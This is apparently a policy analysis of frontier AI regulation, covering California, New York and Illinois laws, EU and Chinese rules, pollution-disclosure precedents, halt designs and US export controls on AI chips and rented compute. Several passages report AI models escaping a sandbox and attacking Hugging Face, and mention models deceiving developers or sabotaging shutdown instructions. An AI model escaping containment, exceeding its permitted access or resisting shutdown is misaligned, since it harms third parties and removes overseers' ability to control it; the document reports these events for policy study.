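Even so, audit requirements had already failed in SB 1047, in the draft of SB 53 and in New York. Illinois legislators could try again with little risk because most of the rest of their bill was already law elsewhere. This is the best evidence so far that copying a weak law can lead to a stronger one. However, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) overstates how much Illinois added. It counts an anonymous internal channel for worried employees as an advance on California's law, but SB 53 already requires one, with the same monthly updates.

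A less noticed section of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* comes closer to a limit. From 1 January 2027, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement and payment of a fee. The statement mostly covers names, addresses and owners, and the Act gives officials no safety grounds for rejecting one. The version that left the state Senate sets the penalty for not filing at $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which a large developer could easily afford. Still, a future legislature could add safety conditions to the statement without creating a permit system from scratch.

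California and Illinois can both let developers follow a federal standard instead of the state's own rules, but Illinois sets stricter conditions. In California, the federal standard must have equivalent incident reporting and address catastrophic risk, and it replaces only the incident rules. Illinois also requires equivalent independent audits, so a federal law that only required disclosure would not qualify.

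### Finding the auditors

Illinois will need qualified auditors by 2028, and California has started to organise them. On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems and must show expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency (CIO Dive).

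Neither law requires a frontier developer to hire anyone. But California's scheme could supply the auditors that Illinois requires, and if a legislator later proposes an audit duty in California, auditors will already be available. Auditors will also have a commercial reason to defend the Illinois law, though they may be less willing to make strict findings because the developers they examine choose and pay them.

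### Europe and China

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI mainly by its use. Negotiators later added duties for general-purpose models, largely in response to ChatGPT. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on their models and publish a summary of their training data. A provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training a model has taken, or will take, more than 10²⁵ operations. For models above this threshold, it must evaluate and secure the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

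A code of practice, which independent experts gave the Commission in July 2025, adds another layer. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign its safety chapter define in advance which risks they will accept, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model by the time of release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

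Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's public web pages with the Act's disclosures to regulators. The more important difference is that the Commission can use the information to seek a model's withdrawal, while California can fine a developer after a violation but has no similar power.

China is a harder case for the theory because its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, is strong enough to replace its rules outright but has layered new ones on top of them instead. In 2018 it required security assessments of online services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force from March 2022, made such services file details in a registry within ten working days of launch. Rules that followed in January 2023 extended the filing duty to synthetic media services.

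The generative AI rules that took effect in August 2023 relied on the existing assessment and registry. In practice, a provider now has to complete the assessment and register before offering a chatbot to the public. Rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026, as the South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026).

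In China, a duty to file after launch became a form of permission before launch in about a year and a half. The regulator could make this change because it didn't need a legislature's consent to tighten its own rules. It probably chose layering because a departmental rule is faster to write than a national statute and can follow each new product. In the United States, New York's office has the nearest equivalent power, though only over reporting.

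### The duties side by side

| Rule | Threshold | Who is covered | What they report | To whom | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS proposal | 10²⁶ operations, or a cluster above 10²⁰ per second | US companies and individuals | Plans, security, test results | BIS, in confidence | $10,000 or a year in prison, or both | Never |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Developers; fuller duties above $500 million revenue | Framework, model reports, incidents, internal risks | Public; Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
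| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | As in California, if the model has a link to New York | Much as in California, plus a disclosure statement | Public; Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations | As in California | Much as in California, plus a disclosure statement and audit | Public; emergency agency; attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027; framework and audit 2028 |
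| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations for systemic risk | Providers on the EU market | Notification, documentation, serious incidents | AI Office; some to the public and other firms | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines August 2026 |
| China's generative AI rules | None based on compute | Public services that could sway opinion | Security assessment, algorithm filing | Cyberspace Administration | Suspension of the service | August 2023 |

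California's SB 813 and AB 1405 are missing from the table because they govern auditors and place no reporting duty on developers.

### One developer in 2027 and 2028

Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, has revenue of $600 million a year and offers the model in all three states and in Europe. The model's training compute is twice the American threshold and twenty times the European one, and the company counts as large.

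In 2027 the company needs a published framework under the California and New York laws. It files disclosure statements in New York and Illinois and pays a share of each regulator's costs. All three states require a transparency report by the day of release, and the company sends summaries of its internal risk assessments to state officials. If it discovers a critical incident on the morning of 1 March, it has until 4 March to tell New York and Illinois, and until 16 March to tell California. In practice, a company that serves all three states will work to the shorter deadline.

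In 2028 Illinois also requires a framework, but the company can largely reuse the one it already has. The company must also hire its first auditor and publish the redacted findings. No American official has the power in either year to refuse the model on safety grounds.

California can fine the company up to $1 million per violation, or about 0.17% of its revenue, while a European fine could reach about $18 million, or 3%.

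If revenue falls to $450 million in 2027, the company stops counting as large in 2028. It then no longer has to publish a framework or hire an auditor, even though the model is as capable as before.

### Duplicate paperwork, exempt firms and unread reports

Lawyers disagree about how well the state laws fit together. DLA Piper (2026) sees an emerging "de facto national standard" for transparency. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes New York's law as another unique state standard, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) advises developers to work out how one compliance programme could meet all three laws. The definitions are nearly identical, so developers can reuse most of the documents with few changes, but the deadlines and recipients differ.

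For a company with $600 million in revenue, the extra forms are a small expense. They may matter more politically, because complaints about conflicting state rules are a good argument for a single federal law that overrides them. States could address this by accepting each other's paperwork or Europe's. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly would treat developers as compliant on safety protocols if they agreed to be bound by the safety requirements under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act.

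The thresholds exclude nearly every company that works on AI. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its own. Legislators meant to spare small firms, but they measured size by revenue. A laboratory with billions of dollars in investment but no revenue would escape the framework and audit duties even if it trained the most capable model in the world. It would still have to report incidents, but the civil penalties in California and Illinois apply only to large developers. California's legislators conceded in SB 53 that smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and that another law might be needed to address them.

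The reports may also go unused. Officials in California and Illinois must review developers' incident reports, but neither state's law requires them to do anything afterwards. Both laws exempt the reports from public records requests. Legislators will instead get an annual summary without names, starting in 2027 in California and by January 2029 in Illinois. The laws cover so few developers that officials may have to leave out most of the useful detail to keep companies anonymous.

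Many serious events may never be reported to officials, because a critical incident generally has to involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the laws define as a danger to more than 50 people or a billion dollars' worth of property. The exception is a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises that risk. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company in 2026, nobody was hurt, so the company would probably have had to report it only if that exception applied. Such near misses are useful to regulators because they come before the damage. New York's office could probably use its rulemaking power to require reports of them, while California and Illinois would need to amend their laws.

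## Making reports lead to limits

Legislators who have passed a reporting law could add audit or licence requirements later, but they would have to take up the subject again and overcome the same companies' opposition. Reports might make that easier in four ways.

Reports can give regulators a baseline, since officials can't sensibly cap something that nobody has measured. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. The paper argues that acting too early may lock in poor rules, while waiting may leave the public exposed. But the evidence has to be comparable, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the law prescribes no particular standards for what developers disclose. As a result, two companies can describe their tests so differently that nobody can tell which is more careful.

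A reporting duty also gives some people a stake in the rule, including officials, auditors, and employees who gain protection when they speak up. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* now works at the California office that receives incident reports, but another has moved to Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI, so the companies gain from this expertise too. SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, as Winshell reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

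Reports can also expose a company to lawsuits and public anger, because outsiders can compare what it published with what it did. Under California's law, only the attorney general can sue over a difference, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Among private parties, only whistleblowers who suffer retaliation can bring cases.

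Finally, a law can attach a consequence to the report itself, such as a pause that starts automatically and ends only when an official lifts it. With a baseline, a constituency or public pressure, somebody still has to decide later that a limit is worth fighting for. Writing the consequence into the law removes the need for that later decision, but it also makes the law harder to pass.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

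Researchers have studied disclosure most closely in chemical pollution. After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands in 1984, Congress added a little-noticed clause to a 1986 law. The clause required large manufacturing plants to report every year how much of each listed chemical they released, but it did not limit the amount. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published each plant's figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. By 2003, more than 23,000 facilities were reporting on about 650 chemicals, according to Trellis' *2003 Toxics Release Inventory Shows Continued Decline in Chemical Releases*.

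Reported releases of more than 300 chemicals fell by over 45% after the programme began, according to *Regulating pollution through information disclosure*, and Trellis reports a further 42% fall between 1998 and 2003. But total releases rose in 2011 for the second year running, although releases into the air fell 8%, FMLink reported in *EPA's 2011 Toxics Release Inventory shows air pollutants continue to decline* (2013).

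It is harder to say how much of the fall was real. A plant can report less because it produces less or because it changes how it estimates its releases. *Are toxics release inventory reductions real?* (1998) presents a survey in which the Hampshire Research Institute telephoned plants to find out how far changes in operations and in production explained the reductions. Disclosure may not have caused even the real reductions. *Regulating pollution through information disclosure* points out that release data exist only for plants that had to report, so nobody can observe what would have happened without the programme.

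The economist Linda Bui linked the inventory to census data on individual petroleum refineries and compared states with different toxics rules. She concluded that refineries released less toxic material per unit of output largely as a by-product of traditional regulation of other pollutants, though disclosure may have contributed. If she is right, ordinary limits caused much of the reduction credited to disclosure.

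Fourteen states went further in the 1990s and made plants write their own plans for reducing pollution, without limiting what they released. These plans closely resemble an AI developer's safety framework. *Are management-based regulations effective?* compared just over 31,000 plants and found that those under such rules cut their releases by more than other plants and took more steps to prevent pollution at its source. The result is encouraging for SB 53, although officials in those states could check a plan against the pounds released, and no such measure exists for AI risk.

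The inventory also gives some support to two of the mechanisms. In 1990 Congress required emission limits for 189 toxic air pollutants, and the EPA's account of the problem cited inventory figures showing emissions of more than 2.7 billion pounds a year. The inventory may have served as a baseline that led to limits within four years, but Congress was amending a Clean Air Act that had contained limits since 1970, and American AI law has nothing comparable to amend.

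The inventory also benefited from having defenders. *Toxics Release Inventory* (Logomasini, 2010) reports that the EPA proposed letting more plants file a shorter form, which the agency said would save 165,000 hours of paperwork and keep 99% of releases on the longer form. The agency finalised a version in December 2006, but Congress reversed it in 2009, when the inventory was over twenty years old. The federal reporting rule for AI never got past the proposal stage.

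### Which reforms last

*Reforms at Risk* (2008), by the political scientist Eric Patashnik, examines what happens to reforms after they pass. It covers reforms that benefit the general public and lack a powerful group behind them, which is also true of most proposed limits on AI. His main finding, he told the Niskanen Center, was that "the political battle doesn't end when laws are enacted". Kelman's *How to sustain reforms* (2008) summarizes him as saying that reforms last best when they change institutions or the way policy is made.

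Two of Patashnik's cases show why some reforms last and others don't. Congress deregulated airlines in 1978 and later abolished the board that had set fares and routes. Airlines then reorganised their businesses around competition, and no board remained to restore the old system. The 1986 tax reform removed many special tax breaks but left the same congressional committees in charge, and lobbyists won new breaks within a few years. A state AI law that sets up an office with its own income and rulemaking power, as New York's does, has a better chance of lasting than one that only requires a web page, which resembles the tax reform.

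A policy can last without expanding, however. Patashnik and Zelizer describe Medicare, the American health programme for older people, as a great political success that built its own support, but it did not lead to coverage for other groups, as some of its sponsors had hoped it would. *How long do policy changes matter?*, a study of American state referendums, finds that policies often persist because people stop paying attention, and it finds no sign that policies create their own support over time. On that evidence, a reporting law could survive for decades without leading to limits.

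### Where the comparison with AI fails

Chemical plants release something every year, so anyone can compare the pounds released this year with last year's total. Catastrophic AI accidents would be rare, so a clean record would be weak evidence of safety. Waiting for enough disasters to estimate the rate would defeat the purpose of preventing them. If 15 developers each went two years without a catastrophe, that would make 30 company-years. A common rule of thumb puts the 95% upper bound on the risk at 3 divided by the number of observations, so the record would still be consistent with a yearly risk of about 10% per company.

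If reporting laws covered more near misses, the reports could provide the missing data. The skills that make an AI model dangerous, such as finding flaws in software, may be what its customers are paying for, whereas a factory can release less solvent and still sell the same paint. Public pressure is also weaker when a state keeps incident reports confidential.

### Four designs

The designs below differ most in what happens when officials do nothing.

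| Design | What starts it | Who has to act | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework with legal force | The company breaks its own promise | The attorney general, who may sue | The company carries on |
| Incident report that opens an inspection | A report | An inspector, by a fixed date | The company carries on, and officials have broken the law |
| Safety case | The developer wants to continue training | The developer, then the regulator | Training stays paused |
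| Discretionary halt power | A dangerous incident | An official, who may issue an order | The model stays in use |

California already has the first design, and it was first tested within weeks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk (Fortune, 2026). A company under such a law has good reason to promise less. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a Future of Life Institute assessment that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause near certain danger points.

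Inspections would address a problem that emerged in July 2026, when OpenAI's escaped models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. A state official told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The attorney general announced an investigation anyway. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the attack, but OpenAI limited them to 18 days of events and they agreed not to assess its safeguards. An inspector with legal powers could set the scope of the examination.

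A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain adopted the method for offshore oil after a 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Operators must now get the regulator to accept their safety case before starting production. An AI developer could face the same duty each time a training run reached a set amount of compute. The main difficulty is that nobody yet knows how to prove a frontier model safe, so a regulator might have to choose between accepting weak arguments and imposing a near-total ban.

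Two bills in Congress come close to this design. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, when the developer has already finished training. The SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican published as a draft, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models even before internal use. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require developers to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest bill so far but criticise its timing, because most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

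The AI Kill Switch Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in July, would give the secretary of homeland security discretion to order a developer to restrict, suspend or shut down a model after certain incidents, such as a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction or causing at least 10 deaths. Defying a shutdown order could cost $20 million a day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'*. That is nearly fifteen times the daily revenue of a company at the bill's $500 million revenue threshold. But the bill applies only if the developer also offers the system to outside users, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, so the bill may not have covered it.

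Governments sometimes halt a release without any such law. The White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to its Mythos model, although it had no specific authority to block the company, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Anthropic could in theory have refused, and a later president might never make such a request.

### One incident, step by step

Suppose that on 1 June 2027 a developer discovers that one of its commercial models has broken out of an internal test and entered another company's servers, without hurting anyone.

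Under the interpretation California officials applied to the Hugging Face attack, the developer doesn't have to tell the state. Even if it reported by the 16 June deadline, no official would have to act.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the incident might qualify because the model pursued a goal its developer never intended. The homeland security secretary would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and could then order the company to cut the model's computing power or switch off a capability. The company would have to comply as soon as practicable. But the secretary could decide to do nothing, in which case the model would stay in use.

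A legislature could instead write a default trigger, under which the developer would have until 4 June to report the incident and suspend the model. The developer could serve customers with an older version during the suspension. An inspector would visit by 18 June, and by 4 July the agency would have to lift the suspension, extend it or set conditions. If the agency missed that date, the suspension would continue, so delay would not help the developer, as with the freeze in the Sanders and Casar bill. Delay would help if the suspension instead expired on 4 July.

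American drug law once favoured manufacturers by default. Under a 1938 statute, a manufacturer could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the agency, kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly asking for more data, which restarted the 60-day period. After the drug caused severe birth defects abroad, Congress changed the default in 1962, and manufacturers have needed the agency's approval since.

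A default trigger has its own drawbacks. A developer that expects a suspension has less reason to look for incidents, so the law would also need penalties for concealment, protection for whistleblowers and inspections that don't depend on a report. An overworked agency could also keep a harmless model off the market for months.

### Whether disclosure takes the place of limits

Some advocates of limits fear that a reporting law lets politicians claim they have dealt with the problem. After the Hugging Face attack, Mission Local asked Governor Newsom's office about his veto of SB 1047, a stronger bill, and a spokesperson replied that he had since signed SB 53. Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53's concessions followed lobbying by the technology industry.

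Federal politicians have tried similar bargains. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a package that would have required disclosure and outside reviews but overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In September, six companies signed a White House accord promising audits, which President Trump described as "self-policing" (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

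Some evidence points the other way. After Newsom's veto, the realistic alternative to SB 53 was probably no law at all. Public knowledge of the attack also increased demand for rules. The AI Kill Switch Act followed two days after OpenAI admitted its part. OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. By October the head of Trump's AI task force was considering mandatory incident reports, as MeriTalk reported in *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). The task force later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors.

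This evidence supports publicity more than it supports reporting duties, because Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed the attack themselves and California's reporting law did not apply. OpenAI's request would also not give officials the power to refuse a model, and no halt bill has passed.

The danger of substitution seems greatest when a reporting law forbids anything stricter. Trahan has since revised her bill so that it would override only weaker state laws, and neither MONITOR nor SAFE AI would override stronger ones. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls SAFE AI "a floor – not a ceiling". If Congress keeps this approach, states could still add limits after a federal reporting law passes.

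## Repurposing export controls

BIS can block exports of the chips used to train frontier models, although no American official can yet refuse a model itself on safety grounds. Congress gave BIS its export powers to keep weapons and useful technology from hostile states. Since 2022, BIS has extended them, without new legislation, from exported chips to computing power rented over the internet. Export licensing is the closest any American measure has come to a real limit on frontier AI, but it applies almost entirely to companies from a short list of countries.

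### From selling chips to renting them out

The United States has licensed exports for military reasons since the early Cold War. The main statute lapsed in 2001, and presidents used emergency powers to keep its regulations in force until 2018, when Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act as part of that year's defence authorisation bill.

The Act covers "items", which means commodities, software and technology. The government can require a licence to export an item, to reexport it from one foreign country to another, or to transfer it within a foreign country. BIS decides which items need a licence and who gets one, so it can add a product without a vote in Congress. It also claims control over many goods that foreign factories make with American technology, including the AI chips that Nvidia designs in California and a Taiwanese company manufactures. The Act exempts BIS from most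 of the procedures that slow other agencies' rules, and from the usual form of court review. Hacker would expect conversion when a law gives an agency this much discretion and Congress is deadlocked.

BIS first used the law to restrict AI chips on a large scale in October 2022. According to JD Supra, the rule aimed to restrict how Chinese companies obtain, develop and produce semiconductors. Exporting chips above certain speeds to China now required a licence. Nvidia responded with versions that avoided this requirement because they exchanged data with other chips more slowly. A year later, BIS dropped the limit on data exchange and relied mainly on computing power. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gave the purpose as restricting China's access to technology that would modernise its military, which is a traditional use of export controls.

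The 2023 revision also required a licence for chips going to a third country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not mention renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon appeared among the top ten importers of AI chips, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts, and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese companies that could not legally buy the same chips.

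### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to control the global spread of AI chips through BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, but eased trade with 18 close partners and gave most other countries an allocation. Officials would presume approval until a country had used up its allocation, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. The allocations were close to a cap on how much American computing power a country could import.

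The rule also introduced the first American export control on the weights of frontier models. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run it without paying to train it. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a developer would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model (one whose weights are kept private) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Open models, whose weights are posted online for everyone, were exempt. The control did not stop a company from training a model of any size at home.

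The chip industry immediately opposed the rule. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that Nvidia called it "unprecedented and misguided" and said it would do nothing for American security. The industry's trade association, SIA (2025), objected that the rule applied worldwide licensing and national quotas to a vast array of mainstream products, whatever their use.

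Most of the Diffusion Rule's duties were due to start on 15 May 2025. That month BIS told its officers not to enforce them, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The text stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when BIS deleted it along with the control on weights. In the meantime, there was confusion about older controls, because the rule had moved the headquarters test for the most advanced chips into the worldwide licence requirement that BIS was not enforcing. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* describes how BIS had to explain that the older test still applied.

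### The H200 approvals

In December 2025 the Trump administration decided to allow H200 sales to China, which loosened the older controls too. BIS (2026) wrote the decision into its regulations in January, replacing a presumption that it would deny such licences with case-by-case review. The change covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, and AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900, only just qualifies.

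Companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, or about a quarter. These figures come from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), which accompanied licensing records that the committee's Republican chairman released under a power in the 2018 Act. The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026. They included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The Pentagon lists all four as Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips.

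The government had planned to take a 25% fee on the sales, but few of the chips reached China. None had shipped by May. In July a Commerce official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia says they have since stopped. Even so, BIS went from presuming refusal to approving almost 900,000 chips without any change in the statute. It relaxed the limit using the same discretion that had allowed the previous administration to impose it.

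### The remote access rule, step by step

In November 2026 BIS extended its export controls to rented computing power. Its interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on publication on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Companies must obey the rule while BIS collects comments until 19 January 2027. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) calls it the most significant expansion of these controls under Trump.

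A supplier of advanced chips or servers needs a licence if it knows that a data centre, anywhere in the world, provides or will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP (the sum for all the chips involved) to or for a company from a restricted country. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The threshold applies only to computing power that restricted companies can use, so the Japanese operator could rent all 5,000 chips to European tenants for their own work without triggering it. The count also combines data centres that share work as a single system, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a Chinese tenant's chips between two linked sites.

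**Customer checks.** Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable. The supplier must find out how the data centre checks its customers and whether anyone from a restricted country owns or controls those customers. If the operator can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. The checks extend to customers' customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) interprets the rule's preamble to mean that if a French company rented chips in Japan to train a model for a Chinese company, the computing power it used would count toward the threshold.

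Suppose the operator rents a Chinese company 500 chips, which is below the threshold, and a year later the company asks for 800. No chip moves, but BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within Japan, and the operator needs a licence even if somebody else imported the chips. Suppliers must warn their customers about this in writing when they deliver chips without a licence. Operators that were already above the threshold before the rule have 90 days, or until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

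A supplier needs no licence to provide computing power that a restricted company uses only to recommend products or content, as online shops and social media companies do, provided the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. This exception does not cover systems that generate new text, images or software. Katten advises companies to confirm that they can use the exception, because the rule's preamble seems to require a licence after 90 days anyway.

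Exporting advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now also requires a licence, whoever the tenants are, because BIS sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass them on. This raises the number of countries covered by such a requirement from about 40 to about 45, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt from the licence in those five countries if the supplier reports each month's transactions by the first business day of the next month. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the reports' contents, including the parties and their parents, the final destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity. BIS will therefore receive a monthly count of the chips that American companies place in Malaysia, although no American law requires a similar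 count for Texas.

BIS will decide applications for remote access case by case, but it has not published the factors it will weigh. It also has not explained what happens to an operator that applies in time but has no answer when the 90 days run out.

### How much computing power 12 million TPP is

A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

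989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

and the threshold corresponds to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes an estimate of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, which differs only by rounding. In the Japanese example, 500 chips come to 7.9 million TPP and 800 come to 12.64 million. It takes fewer newer chips to exceed the threshold. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 would be enough.

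This is a small cluster for training frontier models. If 760 H100s ran at 40% of peak speed, a reasonable figure for a large training run, they would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. They would need just over a year to reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to reach California's 10²⁶. A Chinese company could still use this allowance to improve or run existing models, or to train smaller ones. But it could not legally rent enough chips at one site for a competitive frontier training run unless somebody obtained a licence.

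The threshold is strict by American standards. The Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice that amount without a licence under its low-volume exception, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS's abandoned proposal for domestic reporting would have covered only clusters equivalent to about 100,000 H100s.

The threshold also looks odd beside the H200 approvals. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so the 150,000 H200s that BIS approved for Tencent equal almost 200 times the amount that now requires a licence when a data centre abroad rents it out. Chinese companies need permission either to buy the chips or to rent them abroad, but BIS has already given it on a very large scale, and the new rule does not prevent it from doing so again.

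### Why this is conversion

BIS describes the rule as "a logical extension of existing controls", but it previously held, in guidance quoted by WilmerHale, that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS had also supported a bill to change this, the Remote Access Security Act. According to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, the bill would let the Commerce Department license remote access if it found a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law, and BIS acted under existing law instead.

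The legal argument depends on an old definition in BIS's regulations, which counts a change in an item's end use within a foreign country as a transfer, even if the item stays in the same building. BIS can therefore say it is licensing a new use of the chip, which is an item, and not the rental, which is a service.

The rule is partly layering, since BIS added a new section to its regulations. The statute's wording has not changed, but BIS now applies it to something it once placed outside its regulations. BIS also reinterpreted the 2023 phrase "for an entity" without changing it. In the rule's preamble, BIS maintains that the phrase always covered chips bought by a Chinese company, or used remotely by one with more than half of a data centre's computing capacity. Companies that read the phrase more narrowly may therefore have been breaking the law for three years, and BIS advises them to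 report themselves.

BIS had prepared for this in May 2025, when it warned that selling chips to data centres that train models for Chinese companies could be a sign of a prohibited military use, as Mondaq reported. A warning is easier to issue than a licence requirement, and companies that ignored this one could hardly claim that what followed surprised them.

### Whether BIS has the authority

WilmerHale doubts that BIS had the power to do all of this. In its view, the rule appears to expand BIS's authority, because BIS now regulates a service that foreign companies provide. The firm also reads BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new statute. The rule does not identify which existing prohibition the 90-day licences would lift or define "significant" computing power, although BIS seems to mean the 12 million threshold.

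These doubts apply less to licences for new chips bound for a data centre, which are ordinary export controls with an unusual condition. The requirement for operators that legally imported their chips years ago is much harder to fit under a law about exports and transfers, especially if neither the chips nor their users have changed. BIS's support for the bill isn't conclusive, since agencies often ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they have.

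A court may never settle the question. The 2018 Act rules out the usual form of judicial review, so an operator would probably have to argue that BIS had acted entirely outside the statute. The companies with the most reason to sue are foreign, and those that depend on further shipments from Nvidia may not want to antagonise the agency that licenses them. American courts have lately been less willing to let agencies read new powers into old statutes, but they have traditionally given the executive more discretion on national security.

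### The Nvidia scandal and the defence bill

The rule appeared during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. On 29 October the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive, who was close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang resigned on 12 November and returned eleven days later after President Trump lobbied the board, according to Lau and colleagues. The day he returned, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive American goods.

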